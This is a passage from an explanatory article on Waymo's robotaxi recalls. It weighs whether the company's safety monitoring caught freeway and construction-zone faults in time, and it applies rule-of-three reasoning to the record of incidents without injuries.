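Remote assistance could be another shared weakness if many cars need help at once, for example when a power cut turns off traffic lights across a city. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a photograph of one Waymo halted in San Francisco during the power cut of December 20, 2025, but a single stopped car doesn't show that the fleet failed together.

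### Caught in time, or lucky so far?

Waymo can fairly describe much of this as a safety process working as intended. It restricted its cars on the day of the flood, and its safety committee met the day after the seven freeway incidents in May. The company then filed recalls without waiting for an injury. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reported injuries from the spring incidents, and Waymo reported no collisions in the fall ones. This is the kind of monitoring UL 4600 calls for. No comparable process exists for human drivers who enter construction zones.

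The same events also support the less reassuring view in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the cars keep meeting new situations as the service expands. In all four recalls, the problem came to light on public roads. The hand-signal recall followed a collision, so Waymo didn't catch every problem before a crash. The safety committee didn't begin reviewing the first Phoenix incident, from April 11, until April 20, a day after five more had occurred. The freeway problem returned after Waymo thought it had fixed it.

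The lack of injuries on freeways is also weaker evidence than it seems. The recalls describe 24 incidents from April to November, none with an injury. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record is consistent with up to a 12% chance of injury per incident. The true limit is higher because many of the incidents happened in groups. Workers might have been injured if they had been standing in those lanes.

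The crash record gives good reason to think that replacing human driving with Waymo's on city streets prevents injuries. The most useful figures for closed lanes would be how many the cars encountered and how many they entered. Eleven failures would be a rate of one in 1,000 if the cars encountered 11,000 closed lanes and one in two if they encountered 22, but Waymo's crash rate would be the same in both cases.
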